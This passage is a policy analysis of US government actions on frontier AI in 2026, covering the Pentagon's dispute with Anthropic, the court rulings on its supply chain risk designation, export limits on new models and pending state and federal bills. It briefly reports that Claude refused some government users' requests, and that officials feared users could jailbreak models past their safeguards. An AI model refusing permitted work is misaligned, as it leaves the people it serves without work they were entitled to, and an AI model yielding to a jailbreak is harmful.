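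Tier 2 also assumes that the company keeps control of its product. A satellite operator can stop taking pictures, and a foundry can suspend a model on its own servers, but the foundry cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Americans could therefore publish an open-weight model only after an equally capable foreign one had appeared. NOAA rejected a similar policy for satellites because it left American companies "no better than tied for first place".

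More worryingly for safety, if a single foreign developer published a dangerous model, the rule would free every American foundry with a similar one from the special conditions. This makes sense for satellite images, because an enemy who can buy a picture abroad gains little from a second seller. It makes less sense for AI, where a cheaper or easier-to-use version of an existing capability could still let many more people misuse it.

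If a government asks for images of its own territory, a licensed company in any of the three tiers must offer them on reasonable terms, unless the law or the licence forbids it. This condition resembles a utility's duty to serve. An AI licence could similarly require foundries to let a government test the models that its citizens use.

### Limits without a formal order

The government can also ask companies to withhold images, or buy exclusive rights to them, as the Pentagon's mapping agency did in October 2001 with a commercial satellite's pictures of Afghanistan. The purchase kept the pictures from everyone else without the use of shutter control.

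*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that during the war with Iran, American companies withheld images of the Gulf from April 2026 at the government's request. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that the American company Planet Labs had restored its Middle East coverage. But in December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that companies were limiting images of the region. US officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using the images to target American bases.

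That fear is reasonable, but the limits clearly did not stop Iran from getting satellite images. Kelevitch reports that the Washington Post found at least 228 damaged buildings and items of equipment across 15 American military sites. The newspaper used 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media, and it checked 109 of them against pictures from a European public programme. The limits may still have delayed Iran's access to images or denied it sharper ones.

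The researcher Ollie Ballinger says companies agree to these requests because the US government is their biggest customer (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*). The 2020 rule's limits on shutter control do little to help a journalist when a company agrees to an informal request. A foundry with large defence contracts might also agree if officials asked it to drop a customer.

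### Satellite exports and GPS

The best-known case of over-restriction began in February 1996, when a Chinese rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite crashed shortly after lift-off. Engineers from American companies helped review the failure, and a congressional committee later concluded that such help could improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list from March 1999. Satellite sales to allies then required the same kind of licence as weapons sales, as did many parts and technical discussions.

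The American satellite industry reported that its share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the years after the change. The industry blamed the new rules, but the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s reduced orders, European manufacturers had been improving for decades, and a few large contracts could change the figures a lot.

Better evidence comes from a European manufacturer that designed satellites without controlled American parts, partly so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. American suppliers surely lost those sales because of the rules, though this does not show how much of the overall decline the rules caused. NOAA similarly but cautiously says that some imaging operators set up abroad, "arguably" because American rules were too strict.

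In 2013 Congress let the President reverse the change, and most commercial communications satellites came off the munitions list in November 2014. Exports to China remained banned.

The government took the opposite course with the Global Positioning System (GPS). The military had deliberately degraded the civilian signal, typically limiting its accuracy to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, and civilian receivers became roughly ten times more accurate overnight. Drivers, farmers and phone makers could use the better signal without a licence.

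The degraded signal no longer protected much. Ground stations could already correct the error for nearby users, and the US Coast Guard ran some of those stations. The military had also shown that it could deny the signal to an enemy in one region without degrading it for everyone else, and it kept a more secure signal for its own use.

The two cases do not prove that openness is generally the better policy. The military can jam GPS over a battlefield, but it cannot take back an engineer's knowledge of how to fix a rocket. A model that runs on a foundry's servers is more like GPS, because the foundry can cut off a region or a suspicious customer and keep serving others. Published weights are more like the engineer's knowledge, because they cannot be taken back either. A government could therefore allow wide access to hosted models and still have good reason to be careful about publishing weights.

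### Four cases from one country

All these cases come from the United States, which led the world in each technology when it set the rules. They are not independent, since several involve the same Cold War rivalry and some of the same agencies and companies. They can show that an arrangement such as a private common carrier with directors appointed by the President is legally workable, but not how likely Congress is to choose it for AI. They also do not include controls that may have worked, such as those on missile technology, whose successes are harder to see than lost sales.

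Still, these dates suggest that an excessive AI rule could take years to correct. Congress put satellites on the munitions list within about three years of the crash, and most of them stayed there for almost 16 more. Competitors waited 22 years for a president to use the exception in the Comsat law, and NOAA left its imaging rules in place from 2006 to 2020 while foreign systems multiplied. A similar delay for AI would keep restrictions in force through dozens of new models. Limits that expire unless an official justifies renewing them, like the temporary conditions in tier 3, would reduce that risk.

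## What the US government did in 2026

Congress passed laws before companies could run nuclear reactors or sell satellite images, but in 2026 the Trump administration mostly dealt with frontier AI by using laws written for other purposes or asking companies to comply. The administration had come to office promising to stay out of the industry's way, but Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes how it intervened in one company after another without clear rules.

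| 2026 | Action | Legal power | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Threat to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions | Defense Production Act | Not carried out |
| February | Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and to defence contractors to stop dealing with it | Presidential and Pentagon directives | Ruled unlawful in August |
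| March | First "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic | Title 10, section 3252 | Set aside in August |
| March | Second designation | Title 41, section 4713 | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| April | Objection to giving more organisations access to Mythos | None | Overtaken by events |
| June | Ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export controls | Mythos 5 partly restored after two weeks; a successor to Fable 5 is on public sale |
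| June | GPT-5.6 limited to approved customers | None; a request | Newer OpenAI models are on public sale |
| June to August | Government review before release | Executive Order 14409, which calls it voluntary | Framework finalised in August, still unpublished in mid-October |
| During the year | A 5% stake in OpenAI; backing for "national champions" | Undecided | Only discussed |

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

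American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, which neither side disputes.

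The Pentagon demanded something a bit like a common carrier's duty to serve, under which a telephone company can't refuse a lawful call because it dislikes the caller's purpose. But the Pentagon wanted this right to service only for itself and its contractors.

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

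### What the Defense Production Act allows

The 1950 Act gives the president three main kinds of power. The first is to put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and to direct scarce materials, services and facilities to defence. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The second is to expand production through financial support, including loans and purchases. The third is to demand information, which President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report very large training runs. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office.

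The Act lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. This limit matters for proposals to reserve the best chips for a state project.

According to the law firm Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Defense Production Act would in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's own terms. The Commerce Department's rules make that uncertain, because they let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have replied that it had never sold the military a version of Claude without the two prohibitions.

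The government's best answer would have been that it wanted the same product under different contract terms. The San Francisco court later found that the two prohibitions on the government's version of Claude were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. An order to retrain the model would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model would be a new product. No court has had to decide this question, because Hegseth chose the other threat.

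### Two designations under two laws

Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. On 3 March he made the formal designation under two statutes.

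Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) explains that the section covers the risk that an "adversary" could compromise a system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, covers the same kind of risk from "any person". The head of an agency must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a decision under section 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

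### The San Francisco rulings

Anthropic won twice in the first case. In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation and the two directives. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues*, she thought the designation was probably contrary to law and arbitrary, but her order did not cover the second designation.

Lin's final ruling on 27 August was harsher. The government had justified its three actions solely with a four-page memorandum, written after two of them. It first argued that Anthropic could access its software after delivery, but then backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was a loss of "trust", which it attributed partly to Anthropic's hostility in the press.

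Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She thought the government's behaviour undercut its claim that Anthropic was a danger. Days before making that claim, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national defence. The Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract immediately after he made it, and officials later discussed sensitive work with the Mythos model. Lin did not question the Pentagon's right to buy its AI from another supplier.

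### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

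The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depends on how to read one long definition. A supply chain risk is the risk that any person may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, in order to "deny" or disrupt its function, among other things. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out the steps that followed:

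1. To "manipulate" something can simply mean to control it skilfully, without any bad motive.
2. To "deny" something can simply mean to decline to allow it.
3. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so it controls the product in a way that declines some of its functions.
4. The company's good intentions are therefore irrelevant.

Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote switch. Judge Gregory Katsas answered for the majority that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break. It considered any failure to give prior notice harmless because Anthropic had later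 made its case to the Pentagon and lost.

The Pentagon had some reason to worry. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. Lin examined one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

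Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats.

Henderson's reading is better if context counts as much as dictionary meanings. Either way, the majority's reading has a practical problem. It makes nearly every foundry a supply chain risk, because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests, and it lets an agency head decide which ones to exclude. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

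The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because an "adversary" is narrower than "any person", and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin on that point. Their free speech findings are hard to reconcile, because Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was reacting to a refused contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

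For now, the Pentagon and contractors working for it have lost access to Claude. The Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days of 6 March, or by early September. The ban is narrower than the one Hegseth first announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers in the San Francisco case conceded that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon. That concession covered only the first designation. In February, Trump also ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Claude, but Lin blocked the order in March. Private customers with no defence contracts did not lose access.

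### Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government affected ordinary customers more when it intervened in the foundries' sales than when it made its own purchases. In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120, partly to protect the government's own supply, since more customers would be sharing the same limited compute. A utility would have needed a rule for rationing, but here the government, itself a customer, objected to others getting access. The objection did not hold for long, and about 200 firms had access by early June.

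That month Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the same class of model with limits on cybersecurity and biology questions. It also announced Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected institutions. Within days the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic responded by shutting off both for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

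Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that officials feared users could jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. This is a good argument against requiring perfect safeguards. It would be weaker if Fable 5 were unusually easy to jailbreak, but Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, said almost nobody in the field saw a factual basis for the ban.

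### The legal basis of the June ban

Anthropic called the ban an export control, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that partly lifted it. Wingrove and Metz do not name a statute, but the most likely one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers. Under the department's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This would explain why the ban was based on nationality rather than location. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a general rule.

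Export-control law fits this case imperfectly. Someone using Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, but never receives the weights. The department has advised that letting a foreign customer use software on a remote server is not, by itself, an export of the software. Anthropic might have won on this point, but the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of agencies. The company had also just filed for a share offering, which made suing the government again awkward.

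It negotiated instead. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards because the government could vet a small group of network defenders but not the public. The result resembled tier 3 of the satellite imagery rule as it might apply to AI, but without that rule's criteria or deadlines.

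On the same day, OpenAI announced a similar limit, which the administration had requested but not ordered. GPT-5.6 Sol would go first to about 20 customers approved by the administration. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think the model crossed its own risk threshold and did not want this process to become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest models.

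A company that receives a government request has no order to appeal, as American satellite operators found when officials asked them to withhold images. A would-be customer is in a worse position because it cannot find out why someone else is on the list.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, shortly before the ban, Trump had signed an order on reviewing frontier models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the order's third section. Under that section, security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. A developer may then ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to qualify for review. If it is, the government can examine the model for up to 30 days before release.

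Just Security points out that the order expressly creates no compulsory licensing, and argues that it could not have done so without a statute. If the administration tried, the courts would quickly stop it. The White House also denies setting up a licensing system.

Critics from different political camps think the government's voluntary framework amounts to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation argues in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved right its earlier prediction of involuntary pre-approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) also makes the licensing argument in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, a journal of national security law.

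The Fable case does not quite prove that the review is mandatory in practice. The Commerce Department acted through export controls before the framework existed, so a company could in principle decline the review without breaking any rule. But a foundry that has seen a competitor lose its two best products within days of launch will not care much which office might punish it. The decisive test would be whether a foundry could skip the review, release a covered model and keep selling it.

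Just Security may also be too confident in the courts. Judges can strike down a permit requirement, but it is hard to sue over a request that a company has accepted, and the D.C. Circuit has shown how much it will defer to national security claims.

The administration finalised the framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The secrecy makes the framework worse in some ways than an ordinary licence, such as a satellite company's, whose rules the applicant can read. A start-up building its first frontier model may not know whether it needs to apply.

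The system seems to delay models more than it blocks them. By November the public could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both more capable than the models the government had restricted in June. A delay of up to 30 days before launch also disrupts customers much less than losing a model they have already built into their products. However, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the "chaotic" June ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI, and the executive order does not prevent another ban.

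### Shares in OpenAI and national champions

The government has been much more cautious about ownership. In 2026 there was talk of a 5% government stake in OpenAI, and there were reports of a plan to back certain AI companies as "national champions", firms that a state favours to help them beat foreign rivals. Neither had become policy by early December.

The administration has bought stakes in companies in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants that Intel was already due to receive. It got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. A 5% stake in OpenAI on similar terms would give the government a share of the profits but no control over who can use the models.

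The bigger problem would be a conflict of interest, because officials who approve the customers for one foundry's new model would own part of its competitor. Even if they behaved perfectly, Anthropic would have reason to wonder whether a 30-day review had taken that long for legitimate reasons.

Creating national champions could affect access more than taking a small shareholding would. If the government steered chips, power connections or defence contracts to a few favoured foundries, those foundries could serve more customers, but newcomers would find it harder to get compute. Foreign customers might gain, since champions are supposed to sell abroad, but the ban on foreign nationals would conflict with such a plan. In July 2025 Trump told the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI, and less than a year later the department barred foreign nationals from using two of the best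 American models.

### Limits on seizure

Taking over a foundry would be legally much harder than restricting its products. The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman, and the companies got their mills back.

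Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Congress had allowed some seizures, including under the Defense Production Act, but Truman had not used those procedures, which the government considered too cumbersome. Justice Robert Jackson added the test that later courts have relied on most. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies Congress. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

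A president who seized a foundry today would have little legal authority to rely on. The seizure power in the Defense Production Act expired in 1953. A 1948 conscription law still lets the president take over a plant, in return for fair payment, if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but it would be hard to argue that a file of model weights is a plant. Congress could pass a new law authorizing seizure.

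Even then, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, which courts normally set at market value. Investors recently valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year. Temporary control also requires compensation. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government cover losses from its wartime operation of a coal mine. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Court treated trade secrets as property, so the government would probably have to pay for model weights as well as buildings.

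Restricting what AI companies sell costs the government much less than taking the companies over. Courts rarely order compensation for a regulation unless it destroys most of a property's value, and a few weeks without sales of Fable 5 would almost certainly not meet that standard. A president who wants control of frontier AI therefore has a strong financial reason to leave the companies in private hands and regulate what they may sell and to whom.

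### One administration and mostly one company

Most of these cases involve Anthropic, which the president had publicly attacked, so it is hard to tell how much of the government's conduct was policy on frontier AI and how much was a feud. The best evidence of a policy is that OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the administration, still had to limit its new model. But the two cases are not independent, because OpenAI agreed to the limit two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

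The measures also differ in how easily another president could drop them. A successor could end the customer approvals on the first day, as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rule. Every future agency head will be able to rely on the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

Every measure the government carried out treated frontier models as strategic assets, and none gave customers a right to service or a fair price. This is weaker evidence against utility regulation than it seems, because a president can restrict exports or refuse to buy a product under existing law, but a duty to serve or a cap on prices would need a new statute. A year of presidential action would have looked mostly strategic even if most of Congress had preferred to regulate the models as utilities.

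## US laws and bills on who may train a frontier model

The main US laws and bills on frontier AI address safety and security, and they differ mostly in how far they would let a government interfere with a foundry's work. None of them would create a duty to serve or cap prices.

The mildest measures, California's SB 53 and similar state laws in New York and Illinois, require disclosure. The FRONTIER Act (2026), a House bill, would set similar rules nationwide and add outside audits and emergency powers. Two Senate bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 and the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026 (the Secure AI Act), would require government testing. California's SB 27 would limit how much compute a foundry can use for research. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require foundries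 to get permission to train models.

### Compute thresholds

Most of these texts use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one multiplication. For a language model, a good estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

because each token of training text takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and another four to correct the weights afterwards. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens, needs about 10²⁶ FLOP, the most common threshold in American law.

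An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so that run would take about 70 million chip-hours. Abilene, with the computing power of a million H100s, could in principle finish it in three days, while a university with 1,000 H100s would need eight years. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million.

The threshold therefore separates rich developers from everyone else, and a developer knows which side it will be on before it starts. Critics usually object that the threshold measures a model's size rather than its effects. It can miss a small model trained on genetic data that might help someone design a virus, and cover a much larger one that only writes advertisements. President Biden's 2023 order partly addressed this by setting a far lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological data. A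 model can also do more if its owner lets it reason for longer after training, and none of the thresholds below includes that computation.

Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective every year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-FLOP model three years later with about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, though it is reasonable for choosing whose models to test.

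| | Main requirement | Who is covered | Regulator | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Disclosure | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500m annual revenue | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Disclosure | Much the same | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1m, then $3m for repeats | Enacted |
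| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits, emergency orders | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties for big spenders | Commerce Department | Up to $1m per violation per day; more for defying an emergency order | In House committees |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing before release | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Energy Department | At least $1m a day | In a Senate committee |
| Secure AI Act | Access for the National Security Agency (NSA) before release | Models with dangerous capabilities | NSA and the federal standards institute | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced July 2026 |
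| SB 27 (California) | Limits on research compute | A model over 10²⁵ FLOP and over $1bn a year on frontier research | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1m or a share of revenue, per violation per day | Introduced December 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause, then charters | 10²⁵ FLOP or more, or any listed trait | New Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison | Introduced September 2026 |

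### Disclosure in the states

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistle-blowers (Center Forward, 2026). It addresses "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage. A foundry with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for testing and reducing such risks. California does not judge whether the plan is adequate, so a foundry can comply with a plan that promises little.

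The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The version that became law follows California's "trust but verify" approach (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), though it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. California also began with a tougher bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, came back with SB 53.

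CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring published safety plans. Illinois's SB 315 also requires them, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts would too. The consensus exists partly because governors removed or rejected anything stronger. These laws change almost nothing for customers. They give researchers more published information about a model but no right to test it.

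### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill gives its threshold as "10✖26" operations, which is 260, but its sponsors evidently meant 10²⁶.

The bill has three tiers. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model by the time of its release and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers, defined as those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million, must also publish a safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year and report quarterly on the risks of using their own models internally. They may not develop or run a frontier model without filing a statement that names their main owners. The bill gives the department no grounds for refusing a proper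 statement, so the filing is a registration rather than a licence application.

A developer counts as very large if it has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion. It needs a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, and the verifier reports at least every six months. Unlike in California, the verifier has to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a more useful model is allowed to carry more risk.

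A developer has to pass both the spending and the revenue test to reach a higher tier, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on training but sold nothing would be in the bottom tier. It would not need a safety plan or an audit, and it would not have to report on a model until it released it. Some people worry most about this kind of laboratory because it could build a very capable system without any customers noticing.

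The department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which protects small firms from an ambitious regulator. But as algorithms improve, dangerous models will need less and less compute, so officials are more likely to need to lower the thresholds than to raise them.

The strongest part of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have worked as follows if Commerce had used it against Fable 5, the Anthropic model that the government closed to foreign nationals in June:

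1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, without warning if the danger is too urgent. It can cover everyone or only certain categories of user, such as foreigners.
2. The Secretary sends Congress a copy within three days.
3. Anthropic has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. The decision comes within 30 days.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings.
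5. Anthropic can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

Anthropic would have received written reasons and a hearing, neither of which it had a right to in June. But before a final order, courts could have heard only constitutional claims. The two orders together could last 135 days, and Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue in about twelve weeks. By the time Anthropic won in court, few customers might still want the model.

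The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that reason, but they could still use them if they claimed a smaller or less urgent danger. The government would therefore face fewer limits when its reason for acting was weaker.

Under the FRONTIER Act, information counts as already public only if people can get it from something other than a foundation model, so a foundry probably could not defend itself by pointing to a Chinese model with the same knowledge. This is stricter than the rule for satellite companies, which are exempt from special limits once a foreign competitor sells similar images.

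In return, developers would be exempt from some state laws. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that an earlier draft, released in June, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The July bill's override has no expiry date but covers only state requirements for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. It would override most of SB 53. A state limit on research compute, such as SB 27's, might survive because it falls outside those categories, but the state could lose the reports it needed to enforce the limit.

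### Compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to join a classified testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data or weights on request. They could not release a model until they complied, but the bill sets no minimum score, so a developer that complied could release a model that had tested very poorly. The department would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

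The Secure AI Act, from Democratic Senator Mark Warner, would give the job of testing models to the NSA. A developer would have to give the agency a model's weights, and the software to run it, at least 21 days before release. Executive Order 14409 calls for a similar but voluntary arrangement. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the developer would not need the government's approval, and would not have to fix what the testers found or wait for them to finish.

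A developer that skipped the review would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access before the fines began. The minimum fine would be $100,000 a day, though a court could set a higher one. That minimum is about 2% of what the smallest "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act earns in a day. A leading foundry could treat it as a cost of launching early, but a start-up probably could not.

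Warner avoids the problem with compute thresholds by covering any model that shows, "or could be modified to exhibit", high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. It would cover a small virus-design model but not a huge harmless one. But developers cannot be sure before training whether the law applies to them, and "could be modified" may describe nearly any capable model. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop tests to decide which models are covered, and could change them later.

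The Secure AI Act does more for inspection than the other texts. Companies that run critical infrastructure could test a model in a secure facility before its public release and fix the weaknesses it found in their systems. Researchers could use the facility at subsidised prices, with some limits on what they published. The bill would also put a copy of every covered model's weights in one agency, the NSA, making it a very attractive target for spies. The section requiring access does not limit what else the NSA may do with the weights, such as using them for its own hacking.

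### Limits on research compute

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the newest of these bills. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with the support of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill is meant to slow the process in which AI models help build better ones.

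*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. One caps the percentage of a foundry's compute that can go to frontier research, including training. The other requires a foundry to wait, after it finishes changing a model's weights, before using the model to automate its own research. It may test and sell the model in the meantime. Becker has left the percentage and the length of the wait blank. From July, the Office of Emergency Services could add further limits if it first considered less burdensome options.

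Suppose the cap were 30%, and a foundry with a million chips used half of them for research, as OpenAI did with its compute in 2025. It would have to move 200,000 chips to other work, mostly serving customers. To use 500,000 chips for research again, it would need about 1.67 million in total and enough customers to keep the rest busy. Customers would probably get more capacity and lower prices, which is an unusual result for a safety bill and close to what a utility regulator would want. A laboratory with no customers would have to rent out 70% of its chips or leave them idle, whereas the FRONTIER Act would barely affect it.

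The waiting period would also let a start-up use the foundry's newest model for AI research before the foundry's own staff could. Lifland and colleagues worry that foundries would exploit this by outsourcing research to such firms.

Their main objection is that models under 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt. They think a newly trained small model may already be better than the older, larger ones that a foundry could still use after a delay of several months. They also note that independent checks of the compute reports would not start until October 2028, and that each developer could choose how to count its operations. These criticisms deserve some weight because the critics support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. They hope the bill could gain about a year, but call this quite optimistic.

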